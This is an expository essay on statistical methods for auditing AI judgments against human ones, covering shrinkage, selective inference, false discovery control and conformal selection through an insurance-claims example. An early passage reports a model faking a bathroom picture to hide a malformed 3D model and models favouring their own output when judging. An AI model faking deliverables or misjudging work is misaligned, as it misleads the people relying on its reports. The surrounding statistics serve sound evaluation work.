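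The method used to settle disputes should also not share the AI's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) reviewed studies of a test that detects gut infections by PCR, a method of copying genetic material. Four of the studies had settled disputes with other PCR tests, which the reviewers expected to agree with the new test. These generally did agree with it when it was positive and the standard methods were negative. When the new test was negative and the standard methods were positive, they more often agreed with the standard methods, so they may have been biased toward finding an infection rather than toward the new test.

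AI models have a similar problem when they judge AI work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An insurer that asked its AI to settle disputes with adjusters could therefore confirm many false flags. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes an AI judge that opened both a model's work and a person's and decided whether a client would accept the model's, but it concludes that human judges are still necessary. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom.

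Researchers sometimes use AI judges to create the reference answers. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests systems that match patients to clinical trials. A panel of five GPT-5 judges labeled 552 pairs of patients and trials, and a clinician checked a sample drawn from different groups of pairs. If a tested system makes the same mistakes as GPT-5, those mistakes count as correct, so the result relies heavily on the clinician's check.

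Human judges also make mistakes, and these matter most among the agreements. Suppose the insurer's reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct answers. Among the 240 agreements they re-checked, that would produce about two false alarms, a third of the six shared mistakes they reported. After weighting, those two would add about 90 nonexistent mistakes to the estimate. Asking a senior reviewer to look again at only the six would repeat the problem of discrepant analysis, because it could lower the count but never raise it.

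Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a way to use fallible judges together with a few expert ones. An AI labels everything, two people label a random sample, and an expert settles some of that sample. Items on which the two people disagree have a high chance of reaching the expert, while items on which they agree have a lower chance that is never zero. A statistical model then predicts the expert's answer for every item in the sample. Wherever the expert did answer, the method adds a correction:

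corrected label = prediction + (expert's answer − prediction) / chance of reaching the expert

Suppose the predicted chance that a comment is abusive is 0.8, the expert would say it isn't abusive (0), and the comment has a 1-in-4 chance of being sent to the expert. If it is sent, its corrected label is 0.8 − 0.8/0.25 = −2.4. Otherwise, its label stays at 0.8. A label of −2.4 is meaningless for a single comment, but the average over four equally likely draws is (−2.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0, which is the expert's answer. So the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditor knows each comment's chance of being sent to the expert and the expert is right.

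A second correction of the same form extends the result from the sample to all the items the AI labeled. Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments with real labels from crowd workers. When the ordinary labels were informative, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than when using only the expert's answers. In the simulations, people labeled a tenth of the 50,000 items, and the expert settled between a tenth and a quarter of those.

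## Shrinking the AI's estimate toward the human's

An auditor who has checked a random sample of claims can also use the sample to correct the AI's estimates on unchecked claims. The method is *shrinkage*, moving an extreme estimate toward a reference value by an amount that depends on how reliable the estimate is. In the insurer's audit, the AI's figure is the extreme estimate and the adjuster's is the reference value.

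### Ranking by the expected truth

Smith and Winkler proposed shrinkage as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. Before seeing any estimates, the decision-maker sets a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for the options' true values. The decision-maker also describes how large the estimates' errors tend to be. Bayes' rule combines the prior and this error description with the estimates to give a *posterior* distribution for each true value. The options are then ranked by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

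This works because "unbiased" can mean two things. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of the same true value. But a reviewer knows only the estimate, and wants the average true value among cases with that estimate. Senn (2008) calls these two averages the forward and backward expectations. He compares confusing them to assuming that Europeans must be Greek because Greeks are European.

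A posterior mean is right in the backward sense. Suppose the AI's figure for each claim equals the expected repair cost given everything the insurer knows, including the adjuster's figure. Then the AI's errors average zero among claims with the same known facts, so they also average zero among any claims the insurer picks using only those facts. This includes the 50 claims with the largest gaps, so the apparent edge on them would equal the true edge on average.

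### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

An AI is calibrated in the ordinary sense if the claims it estimates at $5,000 have bills that average $5,000, and likewise for every other figure. That average covers all those claims together, regardless of the adjusters' estimates.

Suppose half of the cars whose repairs the AI estimates at $5,000 need a $4,000 repair and half need a $6,000 one, and the photographs don't show which. The adjuster looks under the car and picks the right figure 80% of the time.

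| Adjuster's figure | AI's figure | Average bill | AI's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,400 | $600 too high |
| $6,000 | $5,000 | $5,600 | $600 too low |

The AI's errors cancel over the two rows, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its estimate is too high wherever it is above the adjuster's and too low wherever it is below. On average, 60% of each gap is the AI's error.

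An audit therefore needs the AI's estimates to be calibrated given the human's answer, and a test that doesn't use the human's answers can't establish that. The insurer could show the AI the adjuster's figure and ask for a new estimate, but would still have to check whether the AI gave that figure the right weight.

### Estimating the correction from checked cases

The auditor can estimate the right weight without writing down a prior:

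1. Draw a random sample of cases and find the true answer for each, as in the sampling designs above.
2. For each case, calculate the truth minus the human's answer, and the gap.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the first number from the second.
4. For every other case, calculate: corrected answer = human's answer + slope × gap.

The slope estimates 1 − λ, the share of the gap that is, on average, the human's mistake. If the AI or the humans tend to err in one direction, the line's intercept will usually be nonzero, and the auditor should add it to the corrected answer.

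On the claim where the adjuster estimated $2,000 and the AI $5,000, a slope of 0.8 gives a corrected estimate of $2,000 + 0.8 × $3,000 = $4,400. A slope of 0.3 gives $2,900. The table compares the effects of adopting the AI's estimate and the corrected one, each as a share of the squared gap.

| Slope | Corrected estimate | Change in expected squared error, AI's figure | Change in expected squared error, corrected figure |
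|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $4,400 | −60% | −64% |
| 0.3 | $2,900 | +40% | −9% |

With a slope of 0.3, the AI is less accurate than the adjusters, so switching to its estimates would increase the error. Moving the adjusters' estimates 30% of the way toward the AI's still reduces the error, because the AI's estimates contain some information that the adjusters' estimates lack. The slope can also exceed 1 when the AI and the human share most of their errors. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the slope is 1.33 and the corrected estimate is $6,000, which is further from the adjuster's figure than the AI's estimate was.

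Checking 100 claims is enough to get a useful estimate of the slope. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin of error is about ±0.08 for a slope of 0.8 and ±0.09 for a slope of 0.3. On a $3,000 gap, the average correction is then uncertain by roughly $250. The bill on any single claim can still differ from the corrected estimate by much more.

### How the ranking changes

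A single slope shrinks every gap by the same fraction, so the flags stay in the same order. Similarly, a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* said that the correction usually changes how much to expect from the best option, but not which option is best.

The order changes when the AI is more reliable on some cases than on others. Suppose the checked sample gives a slope of 0.8 for claims with clear photographs and 0.3 for claims with poor ones.

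| Claim | Photographs | Gap | Slope | Adjuster's expected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poor | $3,000 | 0.3 | $900 |
| B | Clear | $2,000 | 0.8 | $1,600 |
| C | Clear | $1,500 | 0.8 | $1,200 |

A reviewer who sorted by gap would start with claim A, where the expected mistake is smallest. The three gaps total $6,500, but the expected mistakes total $3,700.

### Learning the correction from the gaps

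*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the cases themselves. The best-known one, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, applies when many estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same known size. It pulls each estimate toward the average of them all by a fraction that depends on how widely they spread. If the gaps in an audit average zero, the James–Stein slope is

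slope = 1 − (N − 3)σ_A² / S

where N is the number of cases, σ_A is the standard deviation of the AI's errors and S is the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose the insurer knows that σ_A is $500, and its 10,000 gaps have a standard deviation of $1,118. The variances are then 250,000 and about 1,250,000, and the slope is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The insurer needs the AI's typical error but not the true cost of any particular claim in the audit.

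James and Stein proved that with at least four estimates, shrinking them this way lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. A standard illustration uses 18 baseball players' batting averages over 90 at-bats in 1970, half of them simulated. Shrinking the averages cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season from 0.0425 to 0.0218. But it made the prediction for Roberto Clemente much worse, moving it from .333 to .279 when he went on to hit .346. Clemente really was exceptional, but shrinking removed much of his lead as if it were luck. In an audit, shrinking would likewise make the corrected gaps for an adjuster's worst real mistakes look too small.

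Tweedie's formula lets the amount of shrinkage vary with the size of the gap. Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for picking the largest of many estimates. Applied to an audit, it is

human's expected mistake at gap d = d + σ_A² × (rate of change of log f at d)

where f(d) is the density of cases at gap d, essentially the height of a histogram of all the gaps. Suppose again that σ_A is $500. The insurer counts 84 claims with gaps within $50 of $1,900 and 61 within $50 of $2,100. The logarithm of the count falls by 0.32 over $200, or 0.0016 per dollar. At a gap of $2,000, the adjuster's expected mistake is therefore $2,000 − 250,000 × 0.0016 = $1,600.

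The correction is downward because smaller gaps are more common. Among claims with a gap of $2,000, more would have a smaller gap without the AI's error than would have a larger one. The correction is large where the histogram of gaps falls steeply and almost zero where it is flat.

Geneticists use Tweedie's formula when they test huge numbers of genetic variants and report the strongest associations. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with an older method that corrects each variant's estimate without using the others. The formula needs a good estimate of f, but no stated prior.

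Getting that estimate takes many cases. The usual method, described by García Rasines in *Selective Inference*, is to count the cases in narrow bins and fit a smooth curve to the counts. Among the largest gaps, where a bin may hold one case or none, the fit depends heavily on the type of curve the auditor chose. The formula in this form also requires that the AI's errors be normally distributed, have a known typical size, and be independent of the human's mistakes.

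### When one slope fails

A straight line is the right correction when the AI's and the human's errors are both normally distributed. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the AI's error had a standard deviation of 1 in 98% of cases and 10 in the other 2%, while the human's always had a standard deviation of 2. A line fitted to a large random sample of those cases would have a slope of 0.57.

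| Gap | Human's expected mistake, straight line | Human's expected mistake, correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

The AI's rare large errors lower the line's slope, so the line shrinks ordinary gaps too much. It still shrinks the largest gaps far too little.

Tweedie's formula, used with the AI's overall standard deviation of 1.73, does even worse for the largest gaps. The histogram of gaps is nearly flat there, so the formula barely corrects a gap of 10 and estimates the human's mistake at about 9.6. Because it assumes that the AI's errors are normal, it can only explain so many huge gaps as human mistakes. The auditor can't tell from the gaps alone whether the AI's errors or the human's have the heavy tail, and so has to check some of those cases.

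The auditor can replace the line with a curve. To do this, the auditor divides the checked cases into bands by gap, averages the truth minus the human's answer in each band, and joins the averages smoothly. This again requires extra checks on the largest gaps, since a simple random sample of 500 cases would include only about five with gaps above 7.2.

A *mixture model*, the method behind the correct values in the table, needs fewer checked cases but more assumptions. The auditor has to estimate how common the AI's bad cases are (2% here) and how large its errors are in bad and ordinary cases. At a gap of 8, the human's expected mistake of 2.4 is a weighted average of 6.4 in an ordinary case and 0.3 in a bad one. The human almost certainly made a large mistake if the case is ordinary, but the gap is weak evidence of the human's error if the case is bad. A reviewer who can't tell which kind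 of case it is would do better to re-check the case than to adopt the corrected figure.

A straight-line correction sometimes shrinks the extremes too much. García Rasines reproduces an example from Efron in which 5,000 true values follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal errors added to them. For an observed value of 5, the best straight-line correction gives 3, but the correct posterior mean is about 4. An audit would resemble this example if the AI's errors were roughly normally distributed and the humans occasionally made enormous mistakes.

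### Whether selection still matters

Once the prior and the AI's error distribution are fixed, a claim has the same posterior whether the insurer drew it at random or picked it because its gap was the largest of 10,000. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same for a quantity "chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data". Many statisticians found this disturbing. Frequentists, who judge a method by how it would perform in repeated use, generally agree that selection calls for an adjustment.

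*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) simulated 1,000 batches of ten drugs. The drugs' true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the theoretical slope of true effect on measured effect is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Senn picked one drug at random from each of half the batches, and the drug with the highest measured effect from each of the rest. The simulated slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. The selected drugs had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied the same expected true effect in both groups.

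Senn traces this to the prior. Fixing its mean and spread in advance is equivalent to having already seen infinitely many drugs, so the other nine in the batch add no information. When he then assumed that similar drugs form a class whose average effect is unknown, the two slopes differed. In another of his examples, a drug's measured effect is 3 and the other drugs in its class average 1. The simple prior gives a posterior mean of 2. With 100 drugs in the class, the class-based prior gives anything from about 1.0 to just over 2.2, depending on how much true effects vary within the class.

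An insurer could treat each adjuster's claims as a class. If an adjuster's other estimates were almost exactly right, a $3,000 gap is more likely to be the AI's error than if the adjuster were careless. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn says that such a layered prior partly restores the frequentist intuition, without claiming that either the frequentist or the Bayesian school is wrong.

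García Rasines explains a distinction by Daniel Yekutieli that settles much of the dispute for an audit. Suppose a university sees the exam grades only of the students it admits. It can estimate each admitted student's ability with the ordinary posterior, because ability varies from student to student and selection applies to students and grades together. But if it wants to estimate the average ability at the school they came from, it has to allow for having seen only the high grades. The mistake on a flagged claim is like a student's ability, so shrinkage needs no further adjustment. The adjusters' overall error rate is like the school average, so an insurer that estimated it from the flagged claims alone would have to correct for how it chose them.

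### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that ranking by posterior means removes the curse, but asks where the probability distributions come from. If the prior is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Suppose the AI's errors and the adjusters' both have a standard deviation of $500, but the insurer assumes $1,000 for the adjusters. It will use a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect the adjuster's mistake to account for $2,400 of a $3,000 gap, when the correct figure is $1,500.

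Making the prior vague doesn't avoid the problem. García Rasines shows that the choice of prior matters more when there is selection, because a very wide prior leaves the estimates almost uncorrected. In an audit, treating human mistakes of every size as equally plausible means taking the AI's answer as the truth. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, adds that a prior can be vague about a drug's effect but extremely precise about the distribution such effects come from. Justifying that precision from experience could take hundreds or thousands of known effects. Putting a prior on the prior's own settings still requires a guess at the next level. Hayashi (2025) found that those settings also changed the results significantly, and built a model that uses Efron's correction instead.

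The objection is strongest for one-off decisions, such as an executive's choice among three projects. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can measure the slope by checking a sample, so its correction is an estimate with a margin of error. That estimate applies only to claims like the ones it checked, and the insurer would need a new sample if the AI version or the mix of cars changed. Where no one can establish the truth, as with judgments about hate speech, the slope can't be measured and the prior remains a guess.

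Ben-Haim's alternative does without probabilities. It ranks options by how wrong their estimates could be before the result fell below an acceptable minimum:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / typical size of error

Suppose one claim has a $3,000 gap and a typical AI error of $1,000, and another has a $1,500 gap and a typical error of $250. If only mistakes above $500 are worth pursuing, the claims' robustness is 2.5 and 4, so the reviewer should start with the smaller gap. If the minimum is $1,200, their robustness is 1.8 and 1.2, and the order reverses. The insurer no longer has to choose a prior, but the ranking depends on the minimum it chooses.

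## Statistical guarantees for cases chosen because they look extreme

Shrinkage needs a prior, or enough checked cases to estimate one. *Selective inference* is a family of methods that need no prior and stay valid when someone chooses which cases to report by looking at the data. An insurer could use them to correct the estimate for a claim listed because its gap was large, and to limit the share of false alarms in the whole list.

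### An estimate that had to pass a cutoff

Suppose the AI's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $500, which is the standard error of each gap. The insurer reports a gap only if it exceeds $1,000, or two standard errors. One claim has a gap of $1,250, or 2.5 standard errors. If the adjuster's mistake on that claim were really that large, the gap would fall below the cutoff 31% of the time and go unreported. The gaps that passed would average 3.0 standard errors, which is more than the 2.5 observed, so a smaller mistake explains the observed gap better.

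The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the value that makes the observation most probable. Without a cutoff it would be 2.5. With one, the gap comes from a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the curve above the cutoff c, scaled up so that its probabilities add to one. The estimate is then the mistake μ for which the gaps that pass would average exactly the observed gap:

observed gap = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

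Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a cutoff of 2 and a gap of 2.5, μ is about 0.9 standard errors, or $435. A mistake of that size produces a reportable gap only 13% of the time, but those gaps average 2.5 standard errors.

The table gives this estimate for other gaps, all in standard errors. It also gives the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.

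| Observed gap | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Median-unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Gaps that pass by luck tend to land just above the cutoff, so a gap there is weak evidence of a mistake, and of how small any mistake is. For the gap of 2.5, the corrected 95% interval runs from −5.0 to 4.3, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 before correction. For a gap of 4, the corrected interval runs from 1.6 to 6.0, close to the uncorrected one.

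### The best of several options

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) applies the same reasoning to picking the option with the highest estimate. The winner's estimate had to exceed the runner-up's, so the runner-up's estimate becomes the cutoff.

Their main example is JOBSTART, an experiment that offered job training to high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. The program in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the effects elsewhere were small. The Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues asked whether San Jose's result had been due to luck.

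In simulations modeled on the 13 sites, the usual estimate for the winning site was typically too high by nearly $2,000, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But when Andrews and colleagues corrected the real San Jose estimate, it changed by at most $3, because it was so far above the runner-up's. They conclude that the winner's curse can't explain the failed replication and that the programs' effects differed. They had to reconstruct the sites' standard errors from other published results, but much larger standard errors would not have fit the significance levels reported in the original study.

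The correction mattered more in the paper's second example, which looks at the most promising neighborhoods in each of 50 large US urban areas. These were chosen using estimates of the adult earnings of children who grew up there in low-income families. The gains below are in percentile points of adult income, compared with the average neighborhood where families with housing vouchers lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of 95% interval |
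|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The conditional method's intervals must contain the true value 95% of the time for each possible winner, counting only the occasions when that option wins. The hybrid method only has to meet that rate across all occasions combined, so its intervals can be much narrower. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless someone has a specific reason to want the stricter guarantee.

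An insurer would usually be in a worse position than the JOBSTART researchers. Among 10,000 claims, the largest gap tends to be only slightly larger than the second largest, so a conditional interval for that claim would often be too wide to be useful.

Two familiar alternatives also have drawbacks. Choosing a site with half of the data and evaluating it with the other half removes the winner's curse, but in the JOBSTART simulations it led to worse choices, whose average effect was $514 lower, a drop of more than a quarter. In simulations of the neighborhood data, shrinkage with a normal prior reduced the curse but didn't remove it, and its 95% intervals contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area.

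The same bias affects rankings of people. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that the estimates at the top of a league table are too high and those at the bottom too low. An insurer that ranked its adjusters by average gap would exaggerate the differences between the best and the worst.

### Intervals for a whole list

In the earlier extreme case, where all 10,000 adjusters' figures are right and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of $500, the 50 largest gaps all exceed about $1,400. An ordinary 95% interval extends $980 on either side of the gap, so none of the 50 intervals contains the adjuster's true mistake, which is zero.

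In *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) proposed controlling the *false coverage-statement rate*, the expected share of reported intervals that do not contain the true value. To keep this rate at 5% while reporting 50 claims out of 10,000, the insurer gives each interval a confidence level of 1 − 0.05 × 50/10,000, or 99.975%. Each interval then extends about $1,830 on either side. Among 10,000 claims, chance alone produces two or three gaps larger than $1,830, so two or three of the 50 intervals (about 5%) miss the true value.

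This guarantee applies to the average over the list. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that Benjamini and Yekutieli distinguished it from the stricter guarantee that every interval is right at once. For a 95% chance of no misses, the insurer would need intervals extending about $2,280 on either side of the raw gap. Both kinds of interval are centered on the raw gap, so their midpoints still overstate the mistake.

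Dropping uninformative results can break a guarantee too. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with pictures of vehicles, aircraft and birds. For each of 30 pictures, a standard method listed the classes it might belong to. Three lists left out the right class, a 10% miss rate. Nine lists named all three classes, so they gave no information but couldn't miss. Without those nine, the miss rate was three in 21, or 14.3%. The paper's own method gave 21 informative lists with two misses, or 9.5%.

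### Tuned language models

Researchers have recently applied selective inference to the testing of language models. Developers often try many sets of instructions for a model on benchmark questions and report the best score, much like the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. It freezes the shortlist of instruction sets when the search ends, then takes questions that the search did not use and splits them in half ten separate times. For each split, it uses one half to weight the instruction sets, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the other half to measure the accuracy of the weighted mixture.

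Tests of SIREN covered math and law questions, 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The table shows how far scores from three reporting methods were from a common reference score, in percentage points.

| Questions and search method | Top score | Top scorer, measured on the other half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
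| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 67 of the 176 cases, the top score also led to a different conclusion than the reference about whether tuning had improved on the default instructions, compared with nine cases for SIREN.

This comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the expected accuracy of its own weighted mixture. The weights are nearly equal. Instructions that score 40% get only about 5% more weight than instructions that score 35%, so the mixture performs much like an average member of the shortlist. A developer who deploys the top scorer should expect higher accuracy. The second column measures the top scorer on questions that weren't used to choose it, so the difference between the first two columns is a fairer estimate of how much luck inflated its score. That difference is 0.7 to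 0.9 points in all four rows. With random search, most of the apparent inflation is therefore a real difference between the top scorer and the mixture.

### A limit on false alarms

An insurer may care less about the size of each mistake than about how many flags waste a reviewer's time. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of selected cases that are false alarms. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for limiting it.

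The method starts with a p-value for each flag, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the adjuster had made no mistake. Suppose the insurer flags all ten claims from a small office and will accept a false discovery rate of 20%. The insurer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.20/10.

| Rank | p-value | Rank × 0.02 | At or below the limit? |
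|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .004 | .02 | Yes |
| 2 | .012 | .04 | Yes |
| 3 | .03 | .06 | Yes |
| 4 | .07 | .08 | Yes |
| 5 | .11 | .10 | No |
| 6 | .21 | .12 | No |
| 7 | .34 | .14 | No |
| 8 | .5 | .16 | No |
| 9 | .7 | .18 | No |
| 10 | .9 | .20 | No |

The insurer finds the last rank whose p-value is within the limit for that rank and keeps every flag up to it, which here means four flags. The p-value of a false alarm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even if all ten flags were false alarms, an average of 0.8 of them would have p-values below .08, and 0.8 is 20% of the four flags kept. Under a stricter rule that limits the chance of keeping even one false alarm to 20%, the insurer would compare every p-value with .02 and keep two flags. The usual proof for the first rule assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain way.

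The procedure has to include the p-values of all the claims the insurer searched. If the insurer ran it on only the ten largest gaps out of 10,000, it would probably keep all ten even if every adjuster had been right, because luck alone makes the ten smallest of 10,000 p-values roughly .001 or less. With all 10,000 included, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is .0002, and the procedure would usually keep none of the ten.

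The 20% is also an average over repeated audits, and an empty list counts as having no false alarms. If the adjusters never made mistakes, every flag on every list would be false, and the procedure would meet its guarantee by returning an empty list in at least 80% of audits.

### Getting p-values from checked cases

To calculate a p-value from a normal curve, the insurer has to know how the AI's errors are distributed. If the AI occasionally misreads a file, the resulting gaps will have tiny p-values and look like the adjusters' worst mistakes. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) avoids this by comparing each new case with cases whose true answers are already known. The method, called conformal selection, works with any AI and any distribution of errors.

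An AI that is reliable overall can still be wrong about most of the cases it picks out. In a search for drugs against HIV, only 3% of the molecules were active. A standard method gave each molecule a set of possible answers, either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive", and the set included the right answer 90% of the time. About nine in ten sets included both answers and so couldn't be wrong, which meant that all the errors fell on the molecules the method called active. About 80% of those were inactive. When the researchers raised the required reliability to 99%, more than 35% of the molecules it called active were still inactive.

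Suppose the insurer has checked a random sample of 999 claims. It first defines a false alarm, for instance a claim on which the adjuster was off by less than $500. For each unchecked claim, it then calculates

p = (1 + checked false alarms with a gap at least as large) / (1 + all checked claims)

A new claim has a p-value of 4/1,000, or .004, if three checked false alarms have gaps at least as large as its own. The insurer then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the unchecked claims.

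This means lowering the cutoff for the gap as far as the estimated share of false alarms allows. If there are 10,000 unchecked claims, each false alarm found among the checked claims represents ten among the unchecked ones. The counts below are invented.

| Gap above | Unchecked claims | Checked false alarms | Estimated false alarms, unchecked | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 150 | 1 | 20 | 13% |
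| $1,500 | 400 | 5 | 60 | 15% |
| $1,200 | 700 | 13 | 140 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 260 | 26% |

With a 20% limit, the insurer can keep the 700 claims with gaps above $1,200. The estimates include the formula's extra 1 so that finding no false alarms in a small sample isn't treated as proof that there are none. That 1 represents ten claims, so a list needs at least 50 claims to meet the limit. With only 99 checked claims, it would need at least 500.

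The insurer doesn't have to rank claims by gap. Jin and Candès show that, in large samples, the best ranking starts with the cases most likely to be real. If the AI's errors are heavy-tailed, that ranking would move the largest gaps down. With a poor ranking, the insurer flags fewer claims, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

### Deciding which AI answers to accept

The same method can pick out AI answers that need no human review. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies it to outputs of large general-purpose models, such as reports on medical images. It trains a second model to predict whether each output meets a chosen standard. It then uses these predictions to select outputs, limiting the expected share of those selected that fail, and leaves the rest for human experts.

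*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to dataset labels written by an AI. The adapted version compares each new label only with checked labels that were wrong, and uses the share of wrong labels in the checked sample to set the limit. Without that adjustment, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is too cautious when the AI is fairly accurate.

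In one experiment, the image model DenseNet-161 mislabeled 22.9% of photographs from ImageNet. The researchers checked 1,000 labels, set a limit of 10% and repeated the test 1,000 times with different samples.

| Labels accepted | Share of all labels | Wrong, among those accepted | Correct labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg procedure | not reported | 2.3% | 44% |
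| With the adjustment | 72.8% | 10.0% | 85% |

By these figures, about 57% of the labels that the adjusted method set aside were wrong, compared with 10% of those it accepted, so most of the human effort went to labels that needed correcting. The method accepts fewer answers from a weaker AI. On a set of medical exam questions, a small Llama model was wrong 40% of the time, and the method accepted only 21% of its answers at the same limit.

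A limit on the share of errors counts small and large errors the same. In the earlier example of 50 flags, the AI was closer on 40, but following it on each of the other ten increased the error by $3,000. That list would meet a 20% limit even though the harm averages $600 per flag. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends conformal selection to losses of different sizes, as long as the loss has a known maximum. The insurer could limit the average harm to $100 per accepted flag, or the total harm across all claims if it has a fixed budget for mistakes.

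Conformal selection also requires the user to fix the limit in advance. A reviewer might have time for 100 flags, see that the 20% limit gives only 60, and want to relax it. Trying several limits and keeping the most convenient result would invalidate the guarantee. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) instead describes a method that produces a series of lists, each with an estimate of its share of false alarms, and lets the user choose among them after seeing the data. The paper proves that the true share divided by the estimate averages at most one, whichever list the user chooses. A single estimate can still be far too low, because the guarantee would hold even if the true share were twice the estimate half of the time and zero the other half.

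*ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets reviewers improve the ranking as they work. The method removes the least promising case, reveals its answer if someone has already checked it, and repeats until the estimated share of false alarms among the remaining cases falls below the limit. Along the way, experts can label the removed cases, and the analyst can use those labels to reorder the remaining ones without losing the guarantee.

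### When the checked cases are a poor guide

All these conformal methods assume that the checked cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that only chance determined which cases were checked. A random sample of the claims satisfies this, unlike a file of past customer complaints. As with shrinkage, a new version of the AI requires a new sample.

The assumption also fails if the insurer checks claims at some offices and applies the results to others. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2026) adapts the method to grouped data, allowing offices to differ as long as the new ones resemble the old ones as a group. One approach draws claims at random from each office, so it can give a different list each time. The other always gives the same list but tends to find slightly fewer real cases.

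The reviewers' checks also have to be accurate. If reviewers side with the AI on a third of its false alarms, a list that appears to contain 20% false alarms will actually contain about 30%.

The corrections for a cutoff, a winner or a list of intervals allow for random error but not systematic error. If the AI prices every electric car's battery $2,000 too low, the corrected estimates will still be off by $2,000, just as splitting the data failed to remove the shared error in the refugee simulation. Conformal selection accounts for such errors if the checked sample includes electric cars, but it limits only the overall share of false alarms. If electric cars make up 5% of the list, all of them could be false alarms and the list could still meet a 20% limit. A version by Huang and colleagues sets a separate limit for each group, but it needs enough checked cases in each.

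For the same reason, a 20% limit doesn't mean that each flag has an 80% chance of being right. In the insurer's table, eight checked false alarms have gaps between $1,200 and $1,500, so about 80 of the 300 unchecked claims in that range, or 27%, are likely to be false alarms. Heavy-tailed errors can put the worst flags at the top of the list. In the earlier example of an AI with 2% bad cases, a list of all cases with gaps above 4 would probably meet a 25% limit, even though the AI was rarely closer to the truth at a gap of 9.

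An individual conformal p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks. In one example from Jin and Candès, cases with nothing to find had p-values below .05 more than 9% of the time. The limit on false findings in the list still holds because the method accounts for how common such cases are.

None of these methods limits how many human mistakes stay off the list. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study a system that decides which AI answers to send to an editor. It can send answers that the editor leaves unchanged, or skip answers that the editor would have corrected. The system can track the first kind of error from the editor's responses, but nobody looks at the answers it skips. Mirrokni and colleagues could count the second kind only because their test data included the correct answer to every question. Without such answers, an insurer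 would have to check a random sample of the claims it did not flag.
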